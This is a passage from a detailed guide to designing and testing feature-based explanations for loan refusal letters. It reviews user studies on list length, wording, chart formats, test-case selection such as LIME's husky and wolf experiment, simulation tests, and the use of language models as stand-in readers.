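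The finding about rules may not carry over fully to feature lists, because a reader can scan a set of rules for the line that applies, whereas every line in a feature list counts. Both teams also told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions, so difficulty was more likely to show up as extra time than as mistakes.

Other evidence is less direct. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues found people were most accurate with explanations of at most eight concepts, and that the largest share preferred fewer than 16. That result concerns image models. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment where people predicted a model's output better when the model had two features instead of eight, but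 that experiment changed the size of the model, not just the length of the list.

Shorter lists also leave out more of what the model did. *φ-Table* (2025) describes a method that summarises a model's overall behaviour in a table of its top features. The table usually matched the model better with five or seven features than with three, and the largest improvement often came between three and five.

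None of these experiments varied the number of features shown (k) for a single refused loan and then tested what the applicant understood. Giving three or four reasons is therefore mainly a convention, and the regulator's comment on the number of reasons, discussed in a later section, is not an experimental finding either. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) gives the usual advice that lay readers may have less time than data scientists, and adds that the final decision should be based on user feedback.

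The number of features shown doesn't have to be the same for everyone. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, a few participants suggested hiding every feature below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 5 points, the applicant in the loan example would still see two reasons, but someone who lost 25 points over a single bankruptcy might see only one. A final line could report the remainder: "Other factors lowered your score by 5 points overall." Without it, readers might not realise that the list is incomplete.

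### Direction, size and wording

A list of reasons for a refusal should contain only features that counted against the applicant. A program that sorts contributions by size alone will also list features that helped the applicant, if their contributions are large enough. Suppose the applicant's income had added 12 points instead of 2. The score would be 51, still a refusal, but income would now have the second-largest contribution, so the letter would list a good income as a reason for the refusal.

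Plus and minus signs are a poor way to show the direction of a feature's effect, because their meaning depends on the scale. For example, minus 10 is bad for the applicant on a credit score but good on a risk score. Wording such as "lowered your credit score" is harder to misread.

Size is more difficult to convey. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), people saw an explanation of a predicted health risk with a percentage beside each feature, and had to choose what the percentage meant. The options were:

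- the change in risk if the feature went back to its baseline value;
- the feature's importance relative to the baseline, across different combinations of the other features;
- the feature's share of the predicted risk;
- the average risk of patients with that value.

A layperson could reasonably pick any of these readings. The correct one for a Shapley contribution is the feature's importance across combinations of features, which is probably the last one most people would think of. Ranking the reasons is safer than printing numbers, unless the size of each contribution helps the reader do something.

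Even technically trained people may not want the raw figures. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports feedback from experts who read explanations of recommended machine settings. They skipped the detailed breakdown and looked for the recommendation, so the researchers moved a one-sentence summary to the top. The experts also preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar", and one reviewer with no background in SHAP could not follow the section on SHAP values.

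The reader's own value is more useful. Experts whom Rossberg and colleagues interviewed for their scale said that an applicant wants to know what income the bank used, as well as that it was too low. Adding the reference value shows what "high" or "low" means. The explanations in *Improving Explanations* followed this pattern but left the numbers as the computer produced them, including an age of "40.00" and a customer tenure of "6487.79" with no unit. Some edited examples:

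| In the model | Unclear wording | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| UTIL_R = 0.85 | Utilisation too high | You were using 85% of your card limit. A typical approved applicant uses 30%. |
| INQ = 4 | Excessive inquiries | You recently applied for credit 4 times. A typical approved applicant applied once. |
| CONTRACT_MONTHLY = 0 | Contract category is not month-to-month | You have a two-year contract. |

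The reference point named in an explanation must be the one used to calculate the feature contributions. If the bank measured contributions against all applicants, it cannot write "a typical approved applicant" instead, even if that sounds better.

### Bars, highlighted text or sentences

*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three charts that explained the predicted price of a house. A bar chart gives each feature a bar that points one way if the feature raised the price and the other way if it lowered the price. A waterfall plot starts each bar where the previous one ended, so the bars lead from the average price to the predicted one. A force plot puts all the features on one line, with those that raised the price on one side and those that lowered it on the other.

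In two experiments, 546 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, used two of the charts each and answered nine questions per chart. The waterfall plot shows that contributions add up, but overall people did no better with it than with plain bars, even on questions about adding contributions. They did worse with the force plot in the first experiment. In the study's statistical model, a typical participant got about 87% of the simplest questions right with bars and about 77% with the force plot. Redesigned waterfall and force plots brought no notable improvement in the second experiment, although the force plot's disadvantage was less clear. The researchers tentatively recommend bars.

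The choice of chart did not reduce a more serious misunderstanding that Xuan and colleagues also found. When asked what would happen to the price if a certain feature increased, 91% of participants inferred a rise or a fall from the chart, which cannot show either. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, for example that more crime must lower house prices. People who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly worse. A builder should therefore state next to the chart that it does not predict the effect of changing a feature.

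It is less certain that sentences work better than bars. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the EU's data protection law, several participants found SHAP plots confusing, and one said written text was easier to understand than plots. These comments express preferences and don't measure understanding. A refusal letter with two reasons hardly needs a chart. Bars are more useful to front-line staff who must compare several features quickly.

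Highlighting suits text because it keeps each word in its context, but readers have to work out for themselves why the word matters. People readily come up with reasons, even when there are none. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews as if those words had predicted the reviewer's opinion, and participants made up explanations for them.

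Extra context can help in any format. In the doctoral thesis *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, Bove (2023) started with a display of how much each feature contributed to a car-insurance price, then added background information and ways to explore the explanation. Non-experts in the laboratory understood the expanded display better and were more satisfied with it.

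### Features that puzzle people

Some features are readable but make no sense as reasons. Qu and colleagues trained models to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative. The word "problems" counted towards a positive review, because satisfied customers write phrases like "no more problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" counted towards a negative review, because buyers seldom mention the fit unless it is bad.

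The researchers showed four such words to each of 300 people, split into six groups of 50. The group given no help guessed the direction correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. People both got the direction right and agreed that the model should treat the word as strong evidence in only 25% of cases. The other groups received one or two kinds of help: a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, a sample of those reviews, or typical phrases from each side.

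With the pie chart alone, people judged the direction better but had trouble describing when a customer would use the word that way. They also found the chart no more helpful or trustworthy than no addition at all. Phrases alone helped them describe such situations. Phrases and the pie chart together improved their judgements, their descriptions and their opinion of the system, without increasing their reported workload. None of the additions made people more confident in their answers.

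An added explanation is a further claim about the model, and it can be wrong. These models treat each word separately, so "problems" counts as positive evidence even in a review that complains about "problems with the zip". For that review, a note saying that the customer had no problems would be false, but a note saying that the word appeared more often in positive past reviews would still be true.

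Builders can find many puzzling words automatically. Qu and colleagues asked a language model to rate how positive or negative 600 words sounded, and its ratings correlated at 0.91 with those of their participants. Builders should look more closely at any word that sounds negative but counts as positive. Before writing an explanation for it, they should check that the word also improves predictions on new data, as the researchers did for theirs. Otherwise the explanation may make a fault, such as the accidental link between "Posting" and atheism, seem reasonable.

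## Picking test cases by hand

Once the wording is ready, the builder tries the display on a few cases. Testers usually choose these first cases themselves, because random draws can miss the awkward ones. If 2% of a bank's applicants have no credit history, a random sample of 60 applicants has a 30% chance of including none of them. A tester who wants to see the letter sent to an applicant with no credit history can choose one by hand.

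### Typical, borderline and unusual cases

A good set includes ordinary cases, cases close to the decision threshold, and cases of a kind the model rarely meets. For the loan letter, with its pass mark of 60 and its two reasons, a tester might start with these invented cases:

| Case | What the tester checks |
|---|---|
| Score 41. The missed payment cost 14 points and the card balance 10. | The letter gives these two reasons, in this order. |
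| Score 59. Four features cost 2.9, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.6 points. | A second run of the calculation produces the same two reasons. |
| A bankruptcy cost 25 points, and nothing else cost more than 1. | The letter doesn't present a trivial second reason as if it mattered. |
| The applicant has never had credit. | The reason reads "no credit history", not "oldest account: 0 years". |
| The applicant has a very high income but still scores below 60. | Income is not among the reasons. |

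An ordinary case shows whether the display works at all. Near the threshold, a point or two decides the outcome, and features with similar contributions can easily swap places in the ranking. In unusual cases, the model is more likely to be wrong because it has learned from few similar examples, so the reader most needs to notice a mistake there. A later section describes an experiment that used unusual apartments for this purpose.

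Testers can also choose the model. Nobody knows in advance which features an ordinary model relies on most, so a tester looking at its display mostly judges whether the list is plausible. Testers who deliberately train a defect into a model know one thing that a faithful display must show. For example, a bank could alter a copy of its records so that most of the people who failed to repay had applied on a Tuesday, then train a spare model on that copy. The model's refusal letters should then give the day of the week as a reason. The display has failed if the letters list only sensible reasons, such as card balances.

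The testers must first confirm that the model has picked up the planted defect. If the model reaches its answers some other way, a display that leaves out the defect may be correct. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) stress this point for tests on artificial data in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations.

### Huskies and wolves

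In the best-known test of this kind, from the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They used 20 images, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, in this case taken from an early layer of a large image network. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

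The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the model's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were right. The researchers had also included two wrong ones, a wolf without snow that the model classified as a husky and a husky on snow that it classified as a wolf. The students were asked whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart.

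The students then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the image patches that counted most, and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background as something the model might be using.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
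| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes, even for a small group. More than half of the students had missed the fault before they saw the display, and nearly all of them found it afterward. But Ribeiro and colleagues chose people with training, not laypeople, because the task calls for some familiarity with accidental patterns in data, so the result is weak evidence about what a loan applicant or a bank clerk would notice.

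The planted defect was also easy to see. The model relied almost entirely on the background, and anyone can recognise a patch of snow. Real defects are often weaker, and they can appear on the list alongside features the model is right to use.

The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. It also had no good model for comparison, so the drop in the number of students who trusted the model, from 10 to 3, could have come from a display that makes people distrust every model. The answers about snow are more convincing on this point because the students had identified the actual fault.

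### Choosing between two text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested non-experts, this time using a defect that was already in the data. Participants had to say which of two newsgroup classifiers would work better in the real world. One was the original model, which relied on words like "Posting", and the other was a cleaned version trained without many of the misleading words. To find the right answer, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects and ran both models on them.

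| Model | Accuracy on held-back newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone using the usual accuracy test would choose the original model, which is the worse of the two. The test misses the problem because the held-back messages come from the same newsgroups and have the same headers as the training messages. According to *LIME*, a blog post about the method, one telltale word appears in almost 20% of the held-back messages, and only two of those are about Christianity.

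The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. Each saw six messages with the two models' explanations side by side, and each explanation highlighted six words. The researchers randomized which model appeared on which side. They ran the study in four versions with 100 people each, combining two explanation methods with two ways of choosing the six messages. The explanation methods were LIME and a simpler one that removed the most influential words in turn until the prediction changed.

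People did well in all four versions. They did best with LIME and messages chosen by an algorithm called submodular pick. In that version, about 90% chose the better model. This figure is Grassal's reading of the results chart, given in a student seminar report, *Interpreting Machine Learning Models via Local Linear Approximations* (2018).

Most participants explained that one model clearly used more meaningful words. They were judging by plausibility, which led them to the right answer because the bad model's words looked absurd. It would have misled them if the bad model had relied on sensible-looking words, or the good one on words like "problems" in a positive review. The study shows that laypeople can spot one common kind of fault from a short list of words, but it can't show that a model with a sensible-looking list is good.

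In a second study, researchers asked such workers to repair the original model. Ten people each looked at ten messages with ten highlighted words and marked the words that the model should not use. The researchers retrained the model once for each person, without the words that person had marked. They showed each of the ten new models to five more workers, which produced 50 models, and a final round produced 250. Each worker took 3.6 minutes per round on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know about those pages.

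Workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds when submodular pick chose the messages, compared with 157 when the messages were random, and the resulting models were more accurate. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove, with at least half of them picking each of 174 of the 200 words.

### Submodular pick

Submodular pick chooses a small number of cases whose explanations together show as many of the model's important features as possible. It needs only a list of features and weights for every available case, so it works without knowledge of the subject.

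1. **Explain every case.** Put the results in a table W with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's weight in case i, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. **Score each feature.** For text, the importance of feature j is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), the square root of its column's total. A feature that helps to explain many cases gets a high score.
3. **Define coverage.** The coverage of a set of cases is the sum of Iⱼ over all features that have a weight above zero in at least one of them. A feature counts once, however many of the cases contain it.
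4. **Add cases one at a time.** Always take the case that increases coverage the most, and stop after B cases.

Ribeiro and colleagues show this with five documents and five words, where each entry is 1 or 0. The table below follows their description, but the positions of some entries are illustrative.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
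| Document 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Importance** | **1** | **2** | **1.41** | **1** | **1** |

Word 2 appears in four explanations, so its importance is √4 = 2. Suppose the user has time to read two documents. For the first pick, document 1 would cover a total importance of 1 + 2 = 3, documents 2 and 3 would each cover 2 + 1.41 = 3.41, and documents 4 and 5 would each cover 2. Documents 2 and 3 tie for the highest total, so the algorithm picks document 2, which comes first.

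For the second pick, the algorithm counts only words the user hasn't seen. Documents 3 and 4 add nothing, because the user has already seen words 2 and 3. Document 1 would add word 1, worth 1 point. Document 5 would add words 4 and 5, worth 2 points, so the algorithm picks it. The two chosen documents cover every word except word 1, for a total of 5.41 out of 6.41 points. A tester who had picked documents 2 and 3 would have seen the same two words twice.

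"Submodular" refers to these diminishing returns, where a case adds less when the set already contains similar ones. Comparing every possible set would take far too long when there are many cases. But because returns diminish, picking one case at a time always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried the algorithm with simulated users. They added ten artificial words to a collection of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other, so it looked informative. In the final test data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes. They then trained pairs of models whose accuracy was almost equal on the validation data but differed by at least 5 percentage points on the test data.

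A program simulated the user by marking every artificial word in the explanations it was shown as untrustworthy, then choosing the model with fewer suspect predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick found the better model most often, and its lead over random picking was largest when the program was shown only a few cases. Since the program could only mark words in those cases, a method that shows more of the words had an advantage. Real users may overlook a suspicious word even when it is shown to them, so the studies with crowd workers are stronger evidence.

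To use the algorithm on loan applications with Shapley methods, a builder has to adapt it. These methods give nearly every feature some contribution, so almost any single applicant would seem to cover everything. Setting all contributions outside the top k to zero solves this and matches what customers will see. Images are harder because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next, and Ribeiro and colleagues left that problem to later work. Computing the explanations can also take a long time. At ten minutes per explanation, as with their large image network, 1,000 candidates would take about a week.

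The algorithm works only from the explanations, so it can't lead a tester to a feature that the explanation method has missed. It also tends to leave rare features, like word 1 in the example, until last. A feature that affects one applicant in a thousand may still get the bank into trouble, so testers should add such cases themselves.

### What chosen cases cannot show

A tester can prove that a fault exists with hand-picked cases, but needs a random sample, larger than many people expect, to estimate how common faults are.

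If a share p of all the letters would contain a fault, the chance that n letters drawn at random contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Random cases, no failures found | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

After ten good letters in a row, the tester can't rule out that one letter in four is faulty. If there are at least 30 cases and none fail, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the exact upper limit on the failure rate. For 60 cases the limit is 5%, and a single failure would raise it to nearly 8%.

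The calculation assumes that the cases are drawn at random from those the display will handle in use. Its limit on the failure rate doesn't hold for hand-picked cases, however many there are. If the display fails for every applicant with a short credit history and the tester picks only long-standing customers, a hundred cases will all look fine. Deliberately hard cases mislead in the other direction, since a display that fails on eight out of ten of them might fail on only one in a thousand applications overall. Similarly, the husky model's eight correct answers out of ten can't be used to estimate its accuracy, because the researchers decided how many errors to include.

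The arithmetic also works only if the tester can recognise a failure. A missing unit or an unreadable label is easy to see, but an unfaithful list may look fine. Nauta and colleagues relay the point that an odd-looking list may come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and that looking at the list cannot settle which. So 60 good-looking letters put a limit only on the rate of visible faults. Measuring the others requires tests against the model itself, as when Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME against features they knew to be important.

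### How often researchers stop at examples

Many research papers support their explanation methods with only a few examples that look good. Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve large AI conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. One in three gave only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples for the reader to inspect. 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies, or about 16 papers, involved experts in the field where the explanations would be used.

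The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. The reviewers did not read appendices, so they may have missed some tests. They covered AI conferences but not human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are presumably more common. The 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found for 2023 and 2024 is no reason to think the habit has changed.

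A much smaller figure, less than 1%, has become well known. It comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team worked with a research librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A narrower search for signs of human testing left 253, of which 16 were off topic. The team read the remaining 237 and found that 128 had tested their explanations with people, which is 0.7% of the original total. Suh recalls in an article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

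The 0.7% is best read as a minimum. The narrower search matched only papers whose title or abstract had a word like "human" or "user" shortly before one like "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The word "study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentions only "a user study with 300 participants" would not match, and the paper would count as untested. The full set of 18,254 also includes papers that make no claim about lay readers, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries.

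Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the search is imprecise but argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. Their argument is reasonable, but the search doesn't show how large the error is. The 11% and 22% figures come from reviews that examined every paper in a smaller set, and they are better estimates for the large AI conferences.

Suh and colleagues' finding is more solid. They read 237 papers that used terms suggesting human testing, and 109 of them (46%) had done none. Some of these argued that their method was explainable by design. Others compared its output with labels people had written earlier, which tests agreement with those people, not whether anyone understands the explanation.

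The tests in the other 128 papers were often weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. In many, participants did little more than say whether they found the explanation explainable, or they compared it with a plainly worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. A claim that a display "was tested with users" therefore means little unless the reader knows who the users were and what they had to do.

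### Fixing the cases beforehand

People who choose their examples after seeing the displays tend to keep the good ones, even if they mean to be fair. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related problem in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, and one refusal usually has many such explanations. They call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher under the provider's own selection rule.

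In one example, a bank has refused a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary job. The model would have approved her if she had earned €28,000 and been a man. It would also have approved her if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been a year older. The bank's rule is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, so it should report the first, which has two changes rather than three. But that would reveal that the model uses gender.

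The bank can avoid this by changing the rule. If it measures the distance between the applicant and each alternative on a common scale, the second explanation is slightly closer, at 1.025 compared with 1.044. Distance is a reasonable rule, so an outsider who hears of it only afterwards will see nothing wrong. Hinns and colleagues found that even auditors with full access to the procedure often couldn't detect cherry-picking, because ordinary differences in settings changed the explanations more than the cherry-picking did. They recommend using fixed, reproducible procedures rather than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

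Their study is about choosing between explanations of one decision. A builder has at least as much freedom in choosing which decisions to show, and the same remedy applies. A workable procedure for the loan letter has five steps.

1. **Write down the cases and the expected results before producing any letters.** For an additive model, the tester can calculate the right list by hand. For other models, the tester can still set requirements that every letter must meet: each reason lowered the score, the values match the application, and a second run gives the same list.
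2. **Add a random sample of real refusals.** Its size depends on the claim the bank wants to make. Sixty refusals without a failure support a limit of about 5%.
3. **Include cases where the letter should look wrong.** The model with the planted Tuesday defect is one. Another is an application on which a clerk typed an income of $5,800 instead of $58,000. If the model penalises the false figure heavily, the letter should give the low income as a reason and print the figure, so that the applicant can spot the mistake. A reassuring letter would be a failure in both cases.
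4. **Report every case.** The hand-picked cases and the random sample need separate totals, since only the random sample says anything about rates. If the tester drops a case, the report should give the reason.
5. **Draw a new random sample after every repair.** The builder has by then adjusted the display to suit the old cases, so success on them proves little. They remain useful for checking that an old fault hasn't returned.

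The report can be short: "We picked 12 cases by hand and found 2 failures, both for applicants with no credit history. We also checked 60 refusals chosen at random and found no visible failures, so the rate of visible failures is probably below 5%."

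## Testing whether people can predict the model from the display

A letter can pass every check on hand-picked cases and still give readers a wrong idea of the model. A simulation test looks for this by asking people to predict the model's outputs with and without the display. If they have learned something from the display, they should predict better with it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two kinds of simulation test in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new input. For example, a bank clerk who has read ten decision letters predicts whether the model will approve an eleventh application. In counterfactual simulation, as researchers now usually run it, the person sees a case and its output, then predicts the output after a stated change. In the loan example, the clerk might predict whether the model would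 approve the same application if the card balance were 30% of the limit instead of 85%. If the model responds as the contributions suggest, it would not.

Forward simulation suits front-line staff, who see many decisions and can look for patterns. An applicant usually sees one letter and wants to know what would change the result, so counterfactual simulation is the better test for applicants.

A simulation test has right answers, because the builder can run the model and check people's predictions against its output. Asking people whether the letter was clear measures only their impression of it. Someone who wrongly concludes that paying off the cards will bring approval may well find the letter clear.

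The test measures legibility and faithfulness together. People may predict wrongly because they misread the list or because the list is inaccurate. A tester can separate these causes by using a model so simple that the list is certain to be accurate.

### Ruling out other ways to score well

People can predict a model's output well without learning anything from its explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that rules out the main ways this can happen, and it is still worth copying.

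A LIME display can include the model's predicted output, so people who see it for the case they are predicting can copy the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. People can also learn from examples of the model's decisions without any explanation, so every participant first made baseline predictions from examples alone.

People who know the subject can also score well without understanding the model. The study's two main models were right 81% and 83% of the time, so anyone who knew the true answers could have predicted about four outputs in five. The researchers chose cases so that each model was right on half of them, which cut the expected score from this strategy to 50%. They also required an answer to every question. If people could skip questions, they would answer only the cases an explanation applies to, and an explanation that applies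 to only a few cases would look better than it is.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some came back for a second test, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 answers. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for altered cases before and after seeing explanations of the original cases.

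| Data | Average accuracy before any explanation | Change with LIME | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular (income) | 70.7% | +11.25 points | +2.4 to +20.1 | .014 |
| Text (reviews) | 62.7% | +0.99 points | −8.6 to +10.6 | .834 |

Hase and Bansal tried five explanation methods on both kinds of data, and of the ten combinations, only LIME on tabular data showed a clear improvement. This result supports feature lists but is not conclusive. If none of the ten had any effect and the results were independent, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one p-value this low. The 11.25-point gain also combines the forward and counterfactual tests. When the researchers separated the tests and combined the two kinds of data instead, LIME's gains were 5.7 and 5.3 points, and neither was clearly above zero.

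Some of the improvement in the forward test might come from studying the examples twice. This can't explain all of it, because people using the other four methods also studied the examples twice and gained only 0.3 to 5.3 points on the tabular data.

The result's implications for a refusal letter are less clear. The students had relevant training, and their LIME display gave five features with numerical weights, the starting value, the total and the predicted output. An applicant who receives two reasons and no numbers has far less information.

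One of the review sentences shows how a word list can help people predict the model. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME listed "funny" and "moment" as positive words and "sucks" as a negative one. The altered sentence kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so a reader could work out that the rating would stay positive. With LIME or a second method that showed a similar past case, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

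The model also rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the rating became negative. LIME had listed all three original words, but their weights were too small to give readers reason to expect the change. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right. When every contribution in a list is small, readers can learn little from it about what would change the result, and a ranking without numbers doesn't show them that the contributions are small.

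Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME received the highest average rating on text, 4.78, although it had hardly improved predictions there. Higher ratings did not reliably go with correct answers. On the text data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A modest link is possible, but these results give builders no reason to replace a test with satisfaction scores.

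### What people infer from information left out

Readers can misinterpret an explanation even when it is accurate and easy to read. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) with 200 online workers in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of models that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple enough to read directly, so the researchers knew the explanations were faithful and any mistakes came from the readers.

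Each person saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". Only one of the two statements could be judged true or false from the explanation. The feature importance explanation was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall, not for a single prediction. The chart could show whether glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show the direction of a feature's effect.

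The bar chart gave enough information to judge one statement, and 68% of people judged it correctly. The equivalent figure was 85% for a map of how the prediction changed with two features, 53% for a counterfactual explanation and 50% for a full description of the model. On statements that the explanations did not give enough information to judge, people did best with the counterfactual explanation, with only 39% correct, and significantly worse with the bar chart.

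People who misread the bar chart in this way were also more confident than those who recognised its limits. Participants who scored well on the answerable statements, which tested what the explanations did show, did no better than others on the unanswerable ones.

On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was correct four times, perhaps because they were reluctant to choose it. Some may also have relied on what they already knew about body weight and disease. That would make the result less informative about the chart, but it is still just as worrying for a builder because loan applicants will also rely on what they already know.

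Including "lowered your score" in the letter fills one of these gaps by giving the direction of each contribution, but the applicant still can't tell what a change would achieve. Xuan and colleagues doubt that warnings are enough, because an explanation leaves out too much to list. They suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, but did not test this. In the loan letter, the bank could add one sentence: "Reducing your balance to 30% would not have been enough for approval."

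### How people reason from weights and rules

Knowing how people use a list makes it easier to word well. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 24 university students to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs. One model classified wines by quality and another classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six features. The explanation was either a set of weights, one per feature, or a small decision tree of if-then rules. Both types described the model's general behaviour, not single decisions.

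The researchers identified seven strategies. When shown weights, some students multiplied each value by its weight and roughly added the results, often ignoring the small ones. Others skipped the arithmetic, remembered which way each feature pushed the result, and looked at whether its value was high or low. When shown rules, students followed the branches of the tree.

Students used the remaining four strategies for the counterfactual task, where they had to change one feature enough to reverse the output. When shown weights, they either calculated the change or estimated it intuitively. When shown rules, they moved a value across one of the tree's thresholds. With either format, some repeated a change they had made in an earlier case.

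Rawshan and colleagues then gave 340 online participants 40 forward and 40 counterfactual tasks each. Guessing would score 50% on the forward tasks. These were the clearest differences between the formats:

| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, forward, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Wine, forward, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Wine, counterfactual | 43.6% | 26.8% |

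Rules worked better for the mushroom data, where the features had less straightforward effects, and weights worked better for the wine data. Rules were also harder to remember. When the researchers hid the explanation, accuracy with rules fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine, while accuracy with weights did not change significantly. Memory matters for a refusal letter because an applicant may read it once and apply again months later.

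These figures probably overstate how well the general public would do. The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a simple check of whether they understood the interface and the explanations. That was nearly half of everyone who took the check, and a bank can't exclude applicants for the same reason.

The researchers also built a computer model of how people reason, with settings for factors such as memory and reluctance to spend time. Once tuned to each participant's answers, it matched average forward accuracy to within about two percentage points. It suggested that people using rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of counterfactual tasks, usually with poor results. That figure is the model's estimate, not a count of what people reported doing, and a good fit to these participants doesn't mean the model can predict how new readers will behave.

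### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model make the predictions instead. This method can compare thousands of explanations, but it doesn't directly test whether people can make the predictions.

#### Feature lists put into words

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) turned feature contributions into written explanations. They had three small language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, used an attribution method to find the words and sentences that had most affected each answer, and put the results into a fixed template. For a question about who patented a steam engine in 1805, the word version listed "Arthur" as the most important token, while the sentence version quoted the whole sentence about Arthur Woolf's patent.

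Another language model, GPT-5-mini, tried to predict how the same small model would answer a second question about the passage. It did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, with and without the explanation. The table shows how much the explanation changed the percentage of exactly correct predictions, as a range over the three models.

| Explanation of the first answer | Change in points |
|---|---|
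| Most important word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Most important sentence and word | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Top features, rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Model's own justification, written after its answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Model's own step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |

A single word out of context did not help, and fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of quoting the sentence. Quoting three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Randomly chosen sentences produced a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked one, on the only model for which the researchers compared them.

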